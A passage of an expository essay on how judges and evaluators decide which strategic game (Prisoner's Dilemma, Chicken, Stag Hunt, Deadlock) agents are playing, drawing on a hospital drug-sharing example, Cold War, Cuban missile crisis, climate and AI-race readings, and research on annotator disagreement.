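If B keeps, A prefers to share when 5w > 1 + w, that is, when w > 1/4. If B shares, A prefers to share when 3 + 3w > 5, that is, when w > 2/3. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma when w is below 1/4 and Chicken when w is between 1/4 and 2/3. Above 2/3, A does better by sharing whatever B does.

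More concern for others can lead to Chicken, a game known for its collisions, because an agent with moderate concern would rather give the drug away than see both reserves go to waste, but would still rather have both reserves than share. The order of the games depends on the original payoffs. If T were 3.5 instead of 5, the Prisoner's Dilemma would become a Stag Hunt when w rose above 1/6, and sharing would become dominant when w rose above 0.4.

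Equal concern doesn't change the joint-welfare verdict. The three totals, 6, 5 and 2, become 6(1 + w), 5(1 + w) and 2(1 + w), so both sharing remains best. Judges who use that standard don't need to know how much the agents care, as long as both care equally, but judges who use best reply do. If w is 1/2 for A and zero for B, B will keep, and A's best reply is to share, because that gives A 2.5 instead of 1.5. A judge who thought A cared only about its own hospital would mark the same choice as a mistake.

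The psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut distinguished between these two kinds of payoffs in the 1970s. In their theory, as Steinmann explains, people transform a "given" matrix of outcomes into an "effective" matrix according to their perceptions, values and motives, and the effective matrix guides what they do. In the hospital case, the given matrix could record how many patients each hospital can treat, which an auditor could check, while the effective matrix depends on the agents' minds.

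### What choices can reveal

If the effective matrix determines behavior, judges might hope to work backwards from the behavior to the matrix. Suppose both agents kept their reserves. With the payoffs given earlier for each game, that choice could have made sense in any of the four:

| Game | Keeping was A's best choice if A thought that |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | anything at all |
| Deadlock | anything at all |
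| Stag Hunt | B would share with a chance below one in three |
| Chicken | B would share with a chance above one in three |

The agents may have wanted to keep, or they may have wanted to share but distrusted each other. In Chicken, each may have expected the other to give way. A judge needs to know something about the agents' beliefs to rule out any of these explanations.

Knowing what A would have done after learning B's choice would help. An agent who would share if B shared and keep if B kept has Stag Hunt preferences, and one who would do the opposite has Chicken preferences. But this wouldn't separate a Prisoner's Dilemma from Deadlock, which differ in whether A prefers both sharing to both keeping. The two pharmacists disagreed about that preference, and no single choice in the game can reveal it, because neither agent alone can choose between those two outcomes.

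Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, makes this point about games in general with an example from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy can choose whether to propose to Elizabeth. He would prefer that she accept, but he can't choose between acceptance and refusal because Elizabeth makes that decision.

Choices outside the game can provide evidence. If both hospitals would sign a binding agreement to share, they probably prefer sharing to keeping. If they began to share regularly after months of shortage, that would be strong evidence against Deadlock. But continued refusal would prove little, since many players in Dal Bó and Fréchette's data defected even when cooperation could have earned them more. A judge also has to assume that the agents have the same preferences inside and outside the game, but an agent might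 sign an agreement just to avoid looking selfish.

### Whether payoffs already include everything

The economist Ken Binmore holds that a player's choices define the player's payoffs. As Lehtinen explains, Binmore would first ask what A would do if A knew that B was going to share. If A would keep, the modeler gives A a higher payoff for keeping while B shares than for both sharing. On this view, the higher payoff can't explain why A keeps, because it only records that A would keep. It also follows that if A shares in what looked like a one-night Prisoner's Dilemma, the game wasn't a Prisoner's Dilemma.

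Binmore's approach prevents a common confusion. If someone agrees that the hospitals are in a Prisoner's Dilemma but then says A should share because A cares about B's patients, they have changed the payoffs partway through the argument. Binmore separates modeling a game from analyzing it, and wants the modeler to include every motive at the modeling stage. Lehtinen accepts this rule but rejects the claim that choices define payoffs. If they did, the modeler would need to know what the players do in the game before writing it down, leaving nothing to analyze.

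If Binmore's view were applied strictly to an AI system's own preferences, the system could not play a Prisoner's Dilemma incorrectly, because sharing would only show that the evaluators had the wrong payoffs. But a system acting for Hospital A is supposed to serve the hospital's preferences, which the system's choices don't define, so it can still choose badly for the hospital.

Hausman (2023) argues in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* that a preference is a person's overall ranking of the alternatives, based on everything the person considers relevant. It leads to a choice only in combination with beliefs. An agent who prefers the joint stock may still keep the drug because it falsely believes that the courier has gone home. Beck (2024) describes a similar case in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking that it is avocado.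 Anyone who inferred from this that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful would make bad predictions about what Sam will choose to eat.

Several philosophers have recently defended the view that preferences are just patterns of choice. They point out that economists mostly have data on choices and may not want their theories to depend on a particular account of the mind. Beck replies that economists can treat preferences as mental states without saying how the brain produces them. The objection from belief seems decisive for judges of the hospital case, because the same pair of choices fits four games.

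The economist Amartya Sen raised a different problem in *Rational Fools* (1977), where he distinguished sympathy from commitment. His example, quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), is knowing that others are being tortured. If the knowledge makes someone sick, that is sympathy. If it doesn't make them feel worse off, but they think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, that is commitment. The weight w is a reasonable model of sympathy. An agent acting from commitment could have the original Prisoner's Dilemma ranking and still share the drug, because it thinks keeping it would be wrong.

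Binmore would include the commitment in the payoffs. Hausman would also count it as part of the agent's preferences, because he takes preferences to cover everything relevant to the choice. Sen thinks this loses something, because commitment can lead people to choose something other than what is good for them. So one judge may say that the committed agent was never in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and another that the agent was in one and followed a moral rule. If both judge by best reply, the first would mark sharing as correct and the second would mark it as a mistake, even if they agreed completely about what the agent thought and felt.

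### What this means for experiments

In *Testing game theory*, Weibull (2000) argues that many experiments said to refute game theory never established which game people were playing. In a simple bargaining experiment, one person can divide a sum of money equally or offer the other person 10 percent. If the other person rejects the 10 percent, neither gets anything. Each person can rank the three possible outcomes in six ways, so the same rules and sums of money are compatible with 36 games.

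Researchers used to assume that people cared only about their own money, so when people rejected low offers, researchers concluded that the theory had failed. Weibull replies that the experiments tested several assumptions at once, about what people wanted, how rationally they acted and what they knew about each other. Some people may prefer getting nothing to accepting an insulting offer. Other experiments suggest that more people would accept 10 percent if the other person's only alternative had been to offer nothing, so the amounts of money alone don't determine how people rank the outcomes.

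Guala (2006), in *Has game theory been refuted?*, argues that theorists can't protect game theory from every test by changing the payoffs after each surprising result. According to Guala, better-designed experiments have found behavior that no refinement of people's preferences can account for. If that is right, a judge can't always find a game in which a person's choice was rational.

Two explanations can fit the same choices but predict different ones later. Binmore notes that about half of inexperienced people cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. They may care about the other player, or they may be following a habit that works well among people who meet again. But cooperation in such experiments changes markedly with experience, and in Dal Bó and Fréchette's data it falls when there are no further rounds. We wouldn't expect that if people had a fixed concern for others, so habit seems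 the better explanation for these players.

Weibull also proposes that researchers ask each participant to rank all the possible outcomes, show everyone the rankings, and let them revise until nobody wants to change anything. The revisions might never end. Weibull imagines an older sibling who always wants to differ from the younger one, and a younger one who always wants to copy the older. No pair of rankings would satisfy both, so there may be no game for the researchers to find.

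There may also be more than one consistent game. Suppose each hospital wants to be generous if the other is generous, and selfish if the other is selfish. Then both could be generous or both could be selfish, and complete information about how each responds to the other wouldn't settle which game they are in.

### Choosing a model for a purpose

These difficulties are less troubling if a game is a simplified model that someone makes for a purpose. A pharmacist who wants to predict whether B will send the drug tonight may need only a payoff table for one night. An official designing a regional sharing agreement has to include future nights, because the agreement will depend on them. The pharmacist can call the situation a Prisoner's Dilemma and the official can call it a Stag Hunt without contradicting each other.

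Models can still be wrong. If the drug can't survive the journey, a table that gives both hospitals a benefit from moving it is a bad model for either purpose. A model can also leave out too much to support the verdict someone wants to draw from it. A reasonable test is to add the missing factor and see whether the recommended choice changes. If A should keep the drug in the one-night table but share it once future nights are included, a judge shouldn't use the one-night table to criticize A for sharing.

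This test doesn't settle every modeling choice. Rubinstein wrote that deciding what to include takes "intuition, common sense and empirical data", and a judge can look up only the last of these. Adding the clinic as a player might also change the recommended choice, but whether it should depends on whether A has any obligation to the clinic.

### What more information could settle

The pharmacists could settle some of their disagreements with a few phone calls to ask whether the doses would survive the journey, whether a courier was available, what A's agent had heard about B, and whether the hospitals would have to deal with each other again. To decide whether retaliation could sustain sharing, they only need to agree on whether δ is at least 0.5, not on its exact value.

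Finding out what the agents wanted is harder, although interviews, past choices and their responses to proposed agreements would all help. The agents may not have a settled ranking of the outcomes. When psychologists asked people to picture the same fictional conflict twice, a week apart, some drew almost unrelated games. If an agent's ranking is that unstable, further questions may create a preference instead of discovering one.

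Even if the pharmacists knew everything about the two hospitals, they would still disagree about whether the clinic counts, whether to judge the agent or the hospital as the player, and whether moral commitments belong in the payoffs. If evaluators choose a rule for each of these questions and ask every judge to follow it, the judges may agree, but only because the evaluators made the decision for them.

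Written test cases have a further problem because they are fictional. If the description doesn't specify whether the agents would rather both share or both keep, judges can't find out by investigating. The writer can add the missing information, but the judges will then be agreeing about a different and easier case.

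## How have real disputes been read as different games?

Scholars have read the Cold War arms race, the Cuban missile crisis, climate policy and the race to build advanced AI as several different games each. Real disputes leave records, so people who disagree about which game a dispute was can sometimes find out who was right. In the older cases, scholars have been able to use surveys, recordings and once-secret documents.

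### The Cold War arms race

The standard model of the nuclear arms race was the Prisoner's Dilemma. Disarming counts as cooperating, so T is what a country gets by arming while its rival disarms.

Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, proposed that the superpowers were in a "perceptual dilemma" instead. Each would most like both to disarm, but thinks that the other would most like to be the only one armed. In its simplest form, the two readings compare like this:

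| | What each side wants, best to worst | What each side thinks the other wants |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | T, R, P, S | T, R, P, S |
| **Perceptual dilemma** | R, T, P, S | T, R, P, S |

The dispute is about whether each side preferred mutual disarmament to an advantage over its rival. Counting weapons can't settle it, because a country that expects its rival to arm will arm too, whichever it prefers. Each country can then take the other's weapons as proof that its own suspicion was right.

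Plous therefore looked for evidence of preferences in a survey of the US Senate and of people standing in for the Soviet political elite, and in public declarations from both countries. Plous concluded that the two sides had different payoff tables in mind and that neither table matched the true payoffs.

This evidence bears directly on the disputed preference, but senators have little to gain from telling a researcher that they would like their country to be the only one with nuclear weapons. The stand-ins may also have been wrong about what Soviet leaders wanted. Outsiders saw the rivalry differently. In a later survey of Australian members of parliament, business people, soldiers and peace groups, more respondents saw it as a Prisoner's Dilemma than as a perceptual dilemma.

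The two readings favor different policies. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a country that disarms first gives its rival an advantage, so it needs a way to detect and punish cheating. In a perceptual dilemma, disarming first might correct the rival's mistaken belief. Plous (1987) tested this in an experiment. Some participants faced an opponent who matched their moves, and others faced one who cooperated unconditionally at first and then matched their moves. Matching alone kept participants competitive in both games. Initial cooperation by the opponent made participants cooperate more in the perceptual dilemma than in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

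It matters which reading is correct. But Plous chose the game for the participants, so we can't infer from the results which game the superpowers were in.

### What the archives added

By May 1955, the United States and the Soviet Union were close to agreeing on the main terms of a disarmament treaty, but the negotiations failed. In *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, Evangelista (1990) used declassified American documents to argue that the United States had not wanted an agreement at the time, and concluded that the game was Deadlock. If so, a friendly first move would not have helped, because the United States preferred to keep arming even if the Soviet Union was willing to stop. Someone who knew only that the two sides came close and then failed might instead blame a Prisoner's Dilemma or mutual suspicion.

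Deadlock requires both sides to have that preference, and the American documents are mainly evidence about one side. Still, internal memos are better evidence than a survey, since the officials who wrote them were not trying to impress the public. But they can take decades to come out. In 1982 the Reagan administration refused to declassify much of a June 1955 memo from the secretary of defense to the president. Evangelista obtained the full text only in 1989, so a careful scholar writing in 1985 could easily have chosen the wrong game.

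Evangelista also objects to treating each country as a single player, because some of the pressure to arm came from inside the government. This is the same problem as deciding whether the player is the purchasing agent or the hospital.

*Negotiating Primacy* (2025) gives a reason not to assume that a signed agreement rules out Deadlock. It examines the talks that led to START I, the 1991 treaty that made large cuts in long-range nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted "strategic stability," which originally meant that neither side would gain by striking first in a crisis or by building more weapons. They disagreed about which weapons threatened it. The Soviet Union wanted both sides to limit advanced offensive weapons and missile defenses. The United States wanted to cut heavy Soviet land-based missiles while leaving its own advanced weapons relatively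 unrestricted.

These positions suited each side's forces. By American estimates, the Soviet Union had 75 percent of its strategic warheads on land-based missiles in 1980, compared with 24 percent for the United States. The United States kept half of its warheads on submarines, which were much harder to find. According to *Negotiating Primacy*, the final treaty mostly reflected the American position and helped tip the nuclear balance against the Soviet Union.

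If that is right, coding the treaty as "both cooperate" would be misleading, because one country may have used the negotiations to win an advantage even though both signed. Other historians regard START I as a real step toward a safer balance, and the treaty did cut both arsenals. The disagreement is partly about what should count as cooperation.

The archives were most useful when scholars asked about one negotiation in one year. "The arms race" covers four decades of decisions by changing governments, so the United States could have had Deadlock preferences in 1955 and been in a perceptual dilemma in 1985.

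### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade, and after several days the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw them. The economist Thomas Schelling described such crises as competitions in risk-taking, and many analysts have modeled this one as Chicken, with war as the result if neither side gives way.

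Brams (2001), in *Game theory and the Cuban missile crisis*, argues that Chicken misrepresents what American leaders wanted. Brams gives each side two options. The United States can blockade Cuba or bomb the missile sites, and the Soviet Union can withdraw the missiles or keep them. In this table, 4 is the best outcome and 1 the worst:

| Outcome | Soviet ranking in both models | American ranking in Chicken | American ranking according to Brams |
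|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade, missiles withdrawn | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Blockade, missiles kept | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Air strike, missiles being withdrawn | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Air strike, missiles kept | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The Soviet ranking is the same in both models, but the American rankings differ on four of the six comparisons. The biggest difference is in the last row. In the Chicken model, bombing missiles that the Soviets refuse to withdraw means nuclear war. Brams treats the same bombing as an honorable action that stops the Soviets, and ranks it as the best outcome for the United States.

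Much of this dispute is about what would have happened after an air strike, not about anyone's values. Kennedy put the chance of war during the crisis between one in three and one in two. A judge who thinks an air strike would probably have started a nuclear war should prefer the Chicken ranking, even if American leaders were as determined as Brams believes.

Brams supports the new ranking with three statements. President Kennedy offered to lift the blockade and promise not to invade if the Soviets removed the missiles. Robert Kennedy, his brother and adviser, said that if the Soviets did not remove the bases, the United States would. He also warned that an immediate attack would look like "a Pearl Harbor in reverse." The warning is good evidence that American leaders would not have seen every successful strike as a victory. The threat to remove the bases is weaker evidence, because a player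 in Chicken also wants the other side to believe it won't swerve. Brams's ranking requires the United States to have preferred an air strike to a compromise, and none of the three statements shows that it did.

The eventual compromise is not a Nash equilibrium in either model, because the Soviets would have preferred to keep the missiles if the Americans only blockaded the island. Brams explains the compromise with a "theory of moves," in which players start from an existing outcome, take turns changing their choices, and look several moves ahead.

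Suppose the blockade is in place and the missiles are still in Cuba. If the United States bombs them, the Soviets will do better to withdraw whatever is left. The United States will then stop, leaving both sides with their second-worst outcome, because returning to a blockade would let the Soviets put missiles back. The Soviets can avoid this by withdrawing before any attack, which gives both sides their second-best outcome. Brams admits it is hard to imagine the Soviets reinstalling missiles after an air strike, but finds that compromise is still the rational result if that move is impossible.

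The theory doesn't depend on the doubtful claim that Americans preferred a strike to a compromise. If we swap those two ranks, the same reasoning still leads the Soviets to withdraw first. Brams also finds that compromise in Chicken is stable under the theory of moves, so the way the crisis ended does not show that his ranking is better than the Chicken ranking.

### What kind of ending was it?

People also disagreed about who had won. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* describes early accounts in which a heroic president and his brother made the Soviets back down, and later insiders' memoirs that still claimed victory. If only the Soviets gave way, the result fits an equilibrium of Chicken. But the United States had publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately assured the Soviets that it would remove its missiles from Turkey. Most historians now regard the settlement as a compromise,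 which the simple version of Chicken does not predict.

New evidence about the Cuban missile crisis changed the outcome that the models had to explain. Recordings of White House meetings also weakened the idea that Kennedy's team won by calmly raising the risk of war. The historian Marc Trachtenberg studied the transcripts and concluded that nobody wanted to keep raising the stakes to prove the Americans were more determined than the Soviets.

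However, Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019) make Chicken more realistic in *We Haven't Got But One More Day* by modeling a crisis that develops over time. They argue that both sides lost control over the risk of catastrophe. In a payoff table, war happens only if the players choose the two actions that lead to it, but in a real crisis it can also happen by accident while each side waits for the other to give way. Schelling's version can make an early, firm commitment look attractive, but such a commitment is much harder to recommend if neither side can control the danger.

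Other researchers have asked whether the two governments thought they were in the same game. In the 1980s, Niall Fraser and Keith Hipel built a larger model in which the United States could also do nothing, or combine a blockade with an air strike, and the Soviets could also escalate, giving 4 × 3 = 12 possible outcomes. Brumley (2003), in *HYPANT*, checked the model with new software and found the same two stable outcomes as Fraser and Hipel. The Soviets withdraw the missiles in both, while the United States maintains a blockade in one and does nothing in the other.

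The two-option models treat the blockade as the cooperative choice, which looks odd once doing nothing is added as an option. The blockade was milder than an air strike, but Soviet leaders could reasonably have seen it as hostile.

Brumley reports that Fraser and Hipel also modeled the Cuban missile crisis as a hypergame, in which each side acts on its own picture of the game. That model could help explain why the crisis started. According to Brams, the Soviets expected the United States to avoid severe reprisals once it found the missiles already in place. They may have thought they were entering a game in which the Americans would accept the missiles, and learned only later that the Americans would not.

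The recordings and the Turkish deal ruled out some accounts of the crisis, but more than one payoff table still fits the evidence. Scholars are also explaining different parts of the crisis. Brams's model starts after the blockade has begun, so it can't explain why the Soviets sent the missiles. A model that explains that decision well may still be poor at explaining the final bargain.

### Climate policy

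In the free-rider reading of climate policy, every country benefits from a stable climate but would rather leave the expensive work to others, so each does too little. This resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players, and the usual remedy is an international agreement with monitoring and penalties for countries that don't do their share.

In their 2020 article *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued that the evidence for this reading is weak. They see climate policy mainly as a conflict inside countries, between groups that gain from it and groups that lose. A coal company may oppose a carbon tax even if every other country adopts one, and a solar company may support it even if none does. Using quantitative data, archives and interviews, they found that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries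 do or whether a treaty deals with free riding.

If this view is right, governments should focus less on punishing foreign free riders and more on building domestic support, for example by compensating workers who would lose their jobs.

But a country that ignores what others do could still be free riding, since defecting is the best choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma whatever the others do. Amanda Kennard and Keith Schnakenberg made this kind of objection in a 2023 reply, arguing that Aklin and Mildenberger had misunderstood what collective action theory predicts.

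A simple model shows why some climate action is also compatible with free riding. Suppose there are ten identical countries. Each unit of effort by one country gives every country a benefit of b, and a country that makes an effort of e pays a cost of e²/2. A country that considers only itself maximizes

be − e²/2

and chooses e = b. If it counted the benefits to all ten, it would maximize 10be − e²/2 and choose e = 10b. Every country in this model cuts emissions without a treaty, and none responds to what the others do, yet each makes only a tenth of the effort that would be best for all of them together.

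Domestic conflict can fit into the same model. A government may act as if b were smaller when the coal industry gains influence, and as if b were larger when the solar industry does. Evidence that policy changes with domestic politics would therefore support Aklin and Mildenberger's account of how governments choose, but it would not show that free riding is unimportant. To learn whether it is, researchers would also have to estimate how much more governments would do if they counted the benefits to other countries.

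Aklin and Mildenberger acknowledged that the two theories often predict the same behavior. Their strongest point may be that researchers had accepted the free-rider reading without testing it against domestic politics.

Some disputes are also over how to divide the work. A reviewer of *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* cited a coal amendment at the Glasgow climate talks that favored some countries and left others to do relatively more. All the countries might have preferred either version of the agreement to none. The reviewer also noted that countries could cut emissions a little at a time, checking that others had done the same before continuing, which would turn a single large decision into a repeated game.

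### The race to build advanced AI

The disputed payoffs of advanced AI are mostly in the future. One reading is a Prisoner's Dilemma, as in GT-HarmBench's story about a defense minister and autonomous weapons, where each side would most like to race while the other holds back. This reading supports an agreement that each side can verify and enforce, since a promise alone gives neither a reason to hold back.

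In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue for reading the race to superintelligent AI as a Stag Hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They assume that superintelligent AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. Even under these assumptions, which might seem to favor racing, they argue that states should prefer mutual restraint to winning, because a race would create severe risks of war and of losing control of the AI. The main task is then to convince each side that the other will hold back too, so they recommend international cooperation.

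The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 takes a very different position. Its title begins with *Winning the Race*, and it recommends removing regulatory obstacles, building data centers quickly and exporting American AI to allies. The plan doesn't name a game, but its recommendations would make sense if the United States would rather race than have both sides hold back, as in Deadlock. They could also make sense in a Prisoner's Dilemma with no realistic prospect of an enforceable agreement.

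People can end up with these three games just by disagreeing about the risk. Suppose that winning the race is worth 10 to a country, losing it is worth 0, and mutual restraint is worth 3 to each. If both race, each is equally likely to win. Any race, even by one country alone, has a probability p of ending in a catastrophe worth −20 to both. The payoffs are then:

| Outcome for one country | Expected payoff |
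|---|---|
| It races alone (T) | 10 − 30p |
| Both hold back (R) | 3 |
| Both race (P) | 5 − 25p |
| Only its rival races (S) | −20p |

If p is below 8 percent, both countries prefer a race to mutual restraint, and the game is Deadlock. If p is between 8 and about 23 percent, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Above about 23 percent, even winning the race is worse on average than mutual restraint, and the game is a Stag Hunt.

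These payoffs are invented, and other numbers would move the boundaries. But the example shows that an adviser who wants to race and one who wants a treaty may share values and disagree only about the danger. They could also agree about the danger and disagree about the value of restraint, perhaps because one expects restraint to delay important medical discoveries.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argued in 2025 that states would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI. A country that expects such sabotage to succeed has less reason to race alone, which could turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt even if p stayed the same. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend combining deterrence with competition and efforts to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other hostile groups.

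Leaked documents could show what officials think p is, which would help explain their decisions, but no archive can reveal its true value. If officials underestimate the risk, they could act as if they were in Deadlock when the actual consequences make the situation a Stag Hunt.

### When readings and policies go together

In all four disputes, people tend to prefer the policy that goes with their preferred reading. Peace Magazine's *Riding the Nuclear Tiger* attributes Russian-American hostility to mistrust rather than incompatible interests, which makes disarmament look achievable. The American and Soviet governments each defined strategic stability in a way that made the other side's weapons look like the main problem.

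This pattern doesn't prove bias, because someone who carefully concludes that mistrust causes a conflict ought to favor building trust. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) similarly describes how scholars who blame wars on influential groups, on weapons or on particular states arrive at different kinds of arms control. Bias is more likely when a person keeps the same reading after the evidence for it has disappeared.

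People can also leave preferences unexamined because a game model requires them as inputs. In *Realism, Game Theory, and Cooperation*, Jervis criticized research on cooperation between states for taking preferences as given. A payoff table can make a guess about what a government wants look like a fact, and readers may then argue about the best strategy without questioning the guess.

### Using history to test judgment

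These disputes could be useful test items because new evidence sometimes arrived after people had already decided which game they were looking at. An evaluator could present the evidence in the same order. For the 1955 disarmament talks, a person or an AI system would first see only the public proposals and say which games were plausible. They would then see the internal American memos and could revise their answer.

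| Case | Evidence to show first | Evidence to add later | What a good answer should recognize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disarmament talks of 1955 | Public proposals from both sides | Declassified American memos | A public offer may not reflect a real preference for agreement |
| Cuban missile crisis | The Soviet withdrawal and the American promise not to invade | The private assurance about missiles in Turkey | The settlement was less one-sided than it looked |
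| Climate policy | Countries that cut emissions regardless of what others do | Estimates of the benefits to other countries | Independent action can still involve free riding |

The evaluator could spot some bad answers without knowing which game was the true one. If an AI system said the 1955 talks must have been a Prisoner's Dilemma because both sides kept arming, it would be reasoning badly whatever the memos contained. If it read evidence that the United States did not want an agreement and still recommended a friendly first move as the obvious solution, it would have missed why the evidence mattered.

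An AI system could label a famous case without examining the evidence. For example, it may have read many texts that call the Cuban missile crisis a game of Chicken, and could repeat that label. Changing the names and the setting would make this harder, but might also remove details that affected the real decision. The 1955 talks may be a better test because they are much less famous.

Hindsight can also mislead an evaluator, because knowing that the Cuban crisis ended without a war can make the risks Kennedy took look smaller than they were. An evaluator should therefore date each piece of evidence and ask what would have been reasonable given only the evidence available at the time. The AI race can't yet provide this kind of test, but evaluators could record people's readings and risk estimates now and compare them with what happens later.

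## What does research on annotator disagreement say about a single right label?

If evaluators collect several people's readings of a conflict, they have to decide what to do when the readings differ. Researchers who label data for machine learning have faced this problem for decades. They ask people, called annotators, to mark whether a comment is insulting or which of two chatbot answers is better, and use the labels to train and test AI systems. For a long time these researchers mostly assumed that each item had one right label and that disagreement was a sign of poor work, but many of them no longer believe this.

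### How annotators produce a label

The usual way to set a ground truth is to have several annotators label the same item and take the majority answer. For ratings on a scale, researchers often take the median or mean. Using several annotators per item is expensive, so many projects do it for only a few items. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, noted that most examples in a dataset, often more than 90 percent, have only one annotator. All the annotators label the small remainder, which researchers use to measure agreement.

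Cohen's kappa is the standard measure of agreement between two annotators. In the earlier calculation for GT-HarmBench, chance agreement was one in six because the sample contained six games in equal numbers. Most datasets are less balanced, so researchers estimate chance agreement from how often each annotator uses each label, as *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) explains.

Suppose the two pharmacists read 100 shortage cases and call each one a Prisoner's Dilemma or Deadlock:

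| | Second pharmacist: Prisoner's Dilemma | Second pharmacist: Deadlock | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First pharmacist: Prisoner's Dilemma** | 55 | 15 | 70 |
| **First pharmacist: Deadlock** | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 55 + 25 = 80 cases. If they had handed out their labels at random but at the same rates, they would both have said Prisoner's Dilemma in 0.7 × 0.6 = 42 percent of cases and both said Deadlock in 0.3 × 0.4 = 12 percent. Chance agreement is therefore 54 percent, and

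kappa = (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.57

Now suppose each pharmacist calls 90 of the 100 cases a Prisoner's Dilemma, and they agree on 85 of those and on 5 cases of Deadlock. They agree on 90 cases in total, more than before, but chance agreement rises to 82 percent and kappa falls to 0.44.

The number of labels also affects kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), two annotators made 200 yes-or-no decisions about one set of explanations and agreed on 87 percent of them, for a kappa of 0.74. GT-HarmBench's annotators also agreed about 87 percent of the time, but they chose from six labels, and their kappa was 0.84.

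Kappa doesn't show why people disagree. A low value can mean that the annotators were careless or that the items were ambiguous. A high value can also mislead. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.98 for tweets that all the annotators labeled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 for tweets they labeled more than a day apart. Annotators may be more alert when they label the same tweets at the same time, or they may be talking to each other.

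### The challenge to one right answer

Aroyo and Welty asked people to mark how two medical terms in a sentence were related. One sentence linked gadolinium agents to a disease in patients with severe kidney failure. Some annotators thought it described a cause and others a side effect, and both answers look reasonable. Everyone agreed that a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus was about treatment. But the annotators disagreed about a sentence saying that people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus when antibiotics were in short supply during World War II. Aroyo and Welty concluded that disagreement can show which sentences are unclear.

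They also objected to writing longer instructions, a common remedy for disagreement. Annotators then agree more, but sometimes only because the instructions forbid an answer they consider right. Under one project's guidelines, annotators had to treat locations as permanent, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from the nation's capital counted as saying that she was located there.

Hiring experts did not solve the problem either. Medical experts were 79 percent accurate overall, and crowd workers were 81 percent accurate. The experts sometimes marked a causal relation because they knew it existed, even though the sentence didn't state it. A historian labeling the 1955 disarmament talks could similarly rely on memos that the case description leaves out.

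Four years later, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether disagreement was just noise. They used natural language inference, a task in which people read one sentence and judge whether a second is true. For each of about 500 sentence pairs, 50 raters answered on a sliding scale from definitely false to definitely true.

If raters were making random errors around one right answer, their ratings should form a single cluster. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski removed unreliable raters and set aside ten ratings for each pair. They fitted two models to the remaining ratings, one with a single cluster and one that allowed several, and checked which better predicted the ten they had set aside. Most of the 496 pairs they kept had one cluster, but in 20 percent, a second cluster accounted for more than a fifth of the ratings. Raters disagreed, for example,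 over whether swatting something has to be forceful.

In a separate test by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, people disagreed more when they saw more context, though the researchers had expected the opposite. The variance of the ratings was 0.34 when people compared single words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for a paragraph. Longer texts are more tiring to judge, which may explain part of the increase. Still, evaluators shouldn't assume that a longer case description will make judges agree about the game, because it may give them more to interpret.

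Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, grouped this work under the term "human label variation" and argued that the variation affects how researchers collect data, train models and evaluate them. Perspectivism is the view that researchers should preserve this variation. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) distinguishes weak perspectivists, who keep every annotator's label, from strong perspectivists, who also use the disagreement in training and evaluation.

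The older practice hasn't disappeared. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research from 2020 to 2025 and described a "consensus trap" in which researchers treat disagreement as a technical nuisance. But *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, found a clear change in the models researchers build. Older models estimate how error-prone each annotator is and use this to infer one hidden true label. Newer ones predict what each annotator would say, or what share of people would give each answer.

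Xu and Jurgens trace disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators. In the hospital case, the data might be the source if the description omits whether the doses would survive the journey. The task might be the source if the list of permitted games omits Deadlock. Or the annotators may differ because one pharmacist has seen hospitals cooperate for years while the other has seen them hoard. Most of the models in the survey address differences between annotators, and few address the task. This is a serious gap for game labels, since the answer format alone changed which games Steinmann's participants produced.

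### Mistakes, ambiguous cases and perspectives

When one pharmacist says Prisoner's Dilemma and the other says Deadlock, one of them may have mixed up two payoffs. The description may be ambiguous, so that each filled a gap differently. Or they may agree on the facts but weigh the harm of an interrupted treatment differently. The two labels look the same in all three cases, so researchers need more evidence to tell them apart:

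| Source of disagreement | If annotators label the item again later | If they explain their labels |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | They often withdraw the label | The explanation doesn't support the label |
| Ambiguous item | They may switch, or accept both labels | They fill the same gap in different ways |
| Different perspectives | Each tends to repeat their own label | They appeal to different values or experience |

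None of these signs is certain. A person can repeat a mistake, or change their values.

The standard way to check annotators' consistency is to have them label the same items more than once. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which people gave inconsistent answers about 25 percent of the time across four language tasks. If different annotators also disagree about 25 percent of the time, their disagreement may not reflect any difference in perspective.

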